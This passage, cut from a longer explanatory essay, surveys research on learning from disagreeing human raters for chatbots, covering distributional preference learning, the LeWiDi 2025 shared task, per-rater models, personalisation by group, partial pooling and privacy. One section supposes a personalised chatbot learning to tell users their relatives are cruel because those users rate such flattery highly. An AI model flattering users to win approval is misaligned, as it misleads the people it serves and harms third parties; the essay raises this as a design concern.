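Choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which badly hurts the few who need it. Averaging numerical scores could avoid this if the scores reflected how much each student stood to gain. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. They also warn that giving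 extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread as well as an average value for each reply. In one version,

probability of choosing a over b = Φ((mean of a − mean of b) / √(spread of a² + spread of b²))

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, people should choose the better reply 76% of the time. If one reply has a spread of 3, this falls to 62%. A wide spread warns the developer that something hidden affects people's choices, though it doesn't reveal whether the cause is a conflict of values, different circumstances or careless rating.

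Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on choices raters had made when told to favour either helpful replies or harmless ones. On the combined data, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Their two distributional models did worse when replies were judged by their average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%, but improved to 20.3% and 13.4% when the researchers used the low end of each reply's range of scores instead. Estimating the spread of scores helped only when the researchers used it to judge the replies.

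### Tests of individual prediction

The LeWiDi 2025 shared task, a research competition on learning with disagreements, tested whether systems could predict individual raters' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the four datasets and the results. The simple baseline always predicted the most common label in the training data.

| Task | Raters | Error of the best system | Error of the baseline |
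|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, on a six-point scale | 872 | 15.6% of the scale | 23.9% of the scale |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 28.9% wrong | 31.6% wrong |
| Whether two questions mean the same, on an 11-point scale | 4 | 8.0% of the scale | 36.2% of the scale |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% wrong | 34.5% wrong |

The largest gains came on the two tasks with only four raters, who also explained their labels. The best systems used those explanations, but chatbot users rarely provide anything similar. On the irony task, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline.

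The baseline is also weak because it ignores the text. A model that read each text and predicted the average rating might have closed much of the gap, so these results don't show how much the systems gained by knowing who the rater was. The teams' own experiments are more informative. The overall winner improved a lot when given examples of a rater's earlier labels, but hardly at all when given the rater's demographic details. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found that training on people's own ratings helped by a relatively large margin, while gender, age, race and education made no significant difference. But one LeWiDi team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model.

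Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. They measured how often each pair of raters agreed, grouped similar raters and trained the system to predict each group's label. The experiments covered sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages.

| Average F1 score (out of 100) | Majority labels | Best method with separate outputs |
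|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

Belay and colleagues measured these gains by combining the groups' predictions by majority vote and scoring them against the majority label. The results therefore show that keeping raters apart during training can help a model predict the majority, but not that it helps the model predict dissenters. Many of the datasets had only about three raters, so each "group" was a single person. Some of the baseline figures are also doubtful, since the paper gives the majority method's score for Yoruba sentiment as 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another.

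*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found no such gain in another test. Three crowdworkers had labelled each of 20,148 social-media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained the same language model in three ways.

| Training method | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful–offensive splits |
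|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Accuracy here means matching the label that most raters chose, so a model gets no credit for correctly predicting a dissenting rater's label. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged the separate raters' outputs before scoring them, which they acknowledge could hide minority views. The improvement in confidence may still be useful, because a system with low confidence about a contested reply can pass it to a person instead of confidently mislabeling it.

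### People who disagree with everyone else

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of these methods, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The more often a rater disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that rater's ratings, even though these are the raters the methods should help most. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the scale's squared range (95% interval 1.6% to 3.3%). On a five-point scale, this would raise the squared error from 1.0 to about 1.4.

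The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference to how well the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues had expected more data to help and call the result unintuitive. But it makes sense if the algorithms mostly predict what people in general think, because more ratings from one person would then hardly change the predictions. That would also explain why the algorithms did worse on people who disagree with others. Careless raters could contribute to that second pattern too, because they give random answers, which often differ from other people's and can't be predicted.

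Predicting individual scores is easier than predicting which reply a person would prefer. In experiments on empathic advice, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) attributes 31.0% of the variance in emotional-empathy scores to differences between raters and only 10.9% to differences between texts. A model could therefore predict scores much better just by learning who is lenient. That wouldn't help a chatbot choose a reply, because a lenient person gives every reply a higher score. Tests should measure how often a model correctly predicts which of two replies a person prefers.

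Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on ratings of empathy or emotional support. Researchers have used soft labels to recognise emotions in speech, and *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) applies them to text, but naming the emotion in a message is a different task from judging a reply to it. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*. Their model writes a supportive reply, revises it to suit the user's personality, mood and situation, then learns to favour the revised version. They report fewer unhelpful replies and a better match with users' preferences. However, the training comparisons come from the model's own revisions, not users' choices, so the study doesn't test whether a system can predict what a real person would prefer.

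### When it helps to know someone's group

Suppose a system could accurately predict the preferences of two equally large groups. In group 1, 90% of people prefer the advice-first reply to the feeling-first one. In group 2, 30% do. Sending everyone the advice-first reply satisfies (90 + 30) / 2 = 60% of people. Sending group 1 the advice-first reply and group 2 the feeling-first reply satisfies (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%.

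If the rates are instead 65% and 55%, a large enough study would still find a statistically significant difference between the groups. But most people in both groups prefer the advice-first reply, so choosing by group means sending everyone that reply, and 60% are satisfied either way.

| Share preferring the advice-first reply | One reply for everyone | Best reply for each group | Best reply for each person |
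|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 65% and 55% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Knowing someone's group helps only if it changes which reply the system would send. The last column shows how much disagreement remains within the groups, assuming the system knows exactly what each person wants. In the second row, four people in ten still get the reply they like less, and more information about their group would not change that.

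The 80% figure also holds only if the system always knows which group a person belongs to. If it identifies the right group with probability q, it satisfies (20 + 60q)% of people. It must therefore be right more than two thirds of the time to do better than sending everyone the advice-first reply. At 75% accuracy, it satisfies 65%, a much smaller gain than the first table row suggests. Guessing the group from someone's name or country would also risk stereotyping.

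### A system still has to send one reply

A chatbot has to send one reply, so the developer needs a rule for choosing it from the predicted spread of scores. That rule determines whether modelling the spread was worthwhile. Suppose a system predicts these scores from ten typical users.

| | Predicted scores | Mean | Users giving at least a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling-first reply | Six 5s and four 1s | 3.4 | 6 of 10 |
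| Brief practical reply | Three 4s and seven 3s | 3.3 | 10 of 10 |

If the rule is to send the reply with the highest mean rating, the chatbot sends the feeling-first one, as would a system trained only on averages. If the rule is to send the reply that most people find acceptable, the chatbot sends the brief one, but applying this rule requires data on how widely the ratings vary. The second rule protects people who would hate a reply, but a developer who always followed it might end up with a chatbot whose replies are inoffensive and not very comforting.

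The chatbot could ask instead of guessing. It might write to the woman at work, "That sounds really painful. Do you want help getting through the meeting, or would you rather talk about your sister?" If everyone who answers then gets the reply they want, asking does better than a single reply in both examples, as long as fewer than 40% of people ignore or resent the question. It also does better than choosing by group in the first example if fewer than 20% do. But answering would take up some of the woman's hour, and people in distress don't always know what would help.

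*EMPA* (2026) describes a pilot that gives a good reason to ask the user rather than a substitute. Raters judged empathy while imagining themselves as particular people, such as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. They struggled to do this and fell back on stereotypes, and their judgements drifted over time. Reliable labels would have needed raters who matched each imagined person, whereas in an ordinary conversation the user is already there to ask.

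A chatbot could also follow preferences the user has stated in advance, such as "keep it short" or "don't give advice unless I ask". The chatbot then doesn't have to ask at a bad moment, and the user can see and change the setting. But people may choose their settings on a calm day and want something else in a crisis. One user of an exercise coach liked its reflective questions except when she was stressed. The chatbot should treat a saved preference as a starting point and let a new message override it. If the woman has asked for long conversations about feelings but mentions a meeting in an hour, the chatbot should probably give more weight to the meeting.

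When the user has stated no preference, the chatbot needs a default. The rebuilt rubric accepts replies with at most one question about feelings and at most three suggestions, so the default could acknowledge her tears, offer one step for the meeting and say that the rest can wait. Some people will prefer a different reply, but this default is easy to publish and test, so it keeps much of the accountability that makes averaging attractive.

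Human review suits contested cases where a mistake could do serious harm. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review when experts disagree. But reviewers can't handle every disagreement. If a two-point gap between any two psychiatrists had triggered a review, at least 163 of the 360 replies would have needed one on the boundaries factor alone. Review is more practical before release, when a clinician can examine the test replies that raters disagree on most. During a live conversation, it makes sense mainly when someone may be in danger, and the chatbot should still give crisis contacts while the person waits.

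Jafari and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to clinicians whose priorities fit the setting. A crisis hotline could do this because its staff know roughly why people contact it. A general chatbot's next user might be curious about coping techniques or in immediate danger, so the chatbot would have to adjust during the conversation, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

### Too few ratings, and privacy

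Most chatbot users will rate very few replies, and every user starts with no ratings. Raters in the LeWiDi competition gave an average of about 37 ratings each for sarcasm and 186 for irony, and every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore didn't test how well systems handle new people.

A system can cope with sparse ratings by starting from the average and moving towards the individual as evidence accumulates, which statisticians call partial pooling:

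estimate = population mean + n / (n + λ) × (person's mean − population mean)

Here, n is the number of ratings the person has given, and λ is the random variance in one person's ratings divided by the variance between people. If people's preferences for feeling-first replies have a variance of 0.5 and the random variance is 2, λ is 4. The person's own ratings then get a weight of 20% after one rating, 50% after four and 80% after 16. Averaging and modelling are therefore less opposed than they seem, since the average is the best available guess about someone who has given no ratings.

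Privacy is a more serious objection. A record of how somebody likes to be comforted may reveal grief, family conflict or illness. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share fewer ratings are unlikely to get much worse predictions. They caution that they only compared people who had given different amounts of data, and did not test the effect of removing anyone's data. If the algorithms learn little about individuals anyway, the result is not very reassuring, because a system that did learn about them might well need more data. Asking about preferences during the conversation, or storing a few settings on the user's own device, would reveal much less than a long history of ratings.

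### Giving people what they like

All these methods predict what people will approve of, which may not be what helps them. Averages of users' ratings have the same weakness, but personalisation could make it worse. Suppose 30% of users want the chatbot to blame their relatives in a quarrel. A chatbot trained on average ratings probably won't. A personalised one could learn to tell those users that their relatives are cruel, and the high ratings these users gave it would look like evidence of success.

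It is still unclear whether clinicians' scores predict how people fare later any better than users' own ratings do, so they are not an easy substitute. For now, developers could let people choose how long replies are, how many questions they ask and whether feelings or suggestions come first. The rules on endorsing unproven accusations and responding to suicidal thoughts would stay the same for everyone. A user's wish for agreement would then affect a reply's tone but not its claims about other people.

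### Mistakes that look like perspectives

A method that keeps every score also keeps the careless ones. If a rater skims the woman's message, mistakenly thinks that her sister missed the dinner and marks the advice to apologise as absurd, a soft label will record this as a minority view. A per-rater model may learn to reproduce such errors.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked for signs of such mistakes in the hate-speech data, where raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number highlighted by at least one of them. On posts that split raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is decent evidence that the raters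 weren't just looking at different parts of the post. It doesn't rule out misreading, because two people can highlight the same insult while one misses that the writer was quoting somebody else. The researchers accept that, with three raters per post, they can't separate different thresholds from noise.

One of the LeWiDi datasets shows a better way to catch mistakes. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. The same four people then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, producing 7,732 judgements. Raters of supportive replies could do the same. The rater who confused the two sisters would probably withdraw the score on a second reading. A rater who wrote that an apology is how her family shows love would presumably keep hers, and the developer would have a recorded reason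 to treat it as a perspective rather than a mistake.
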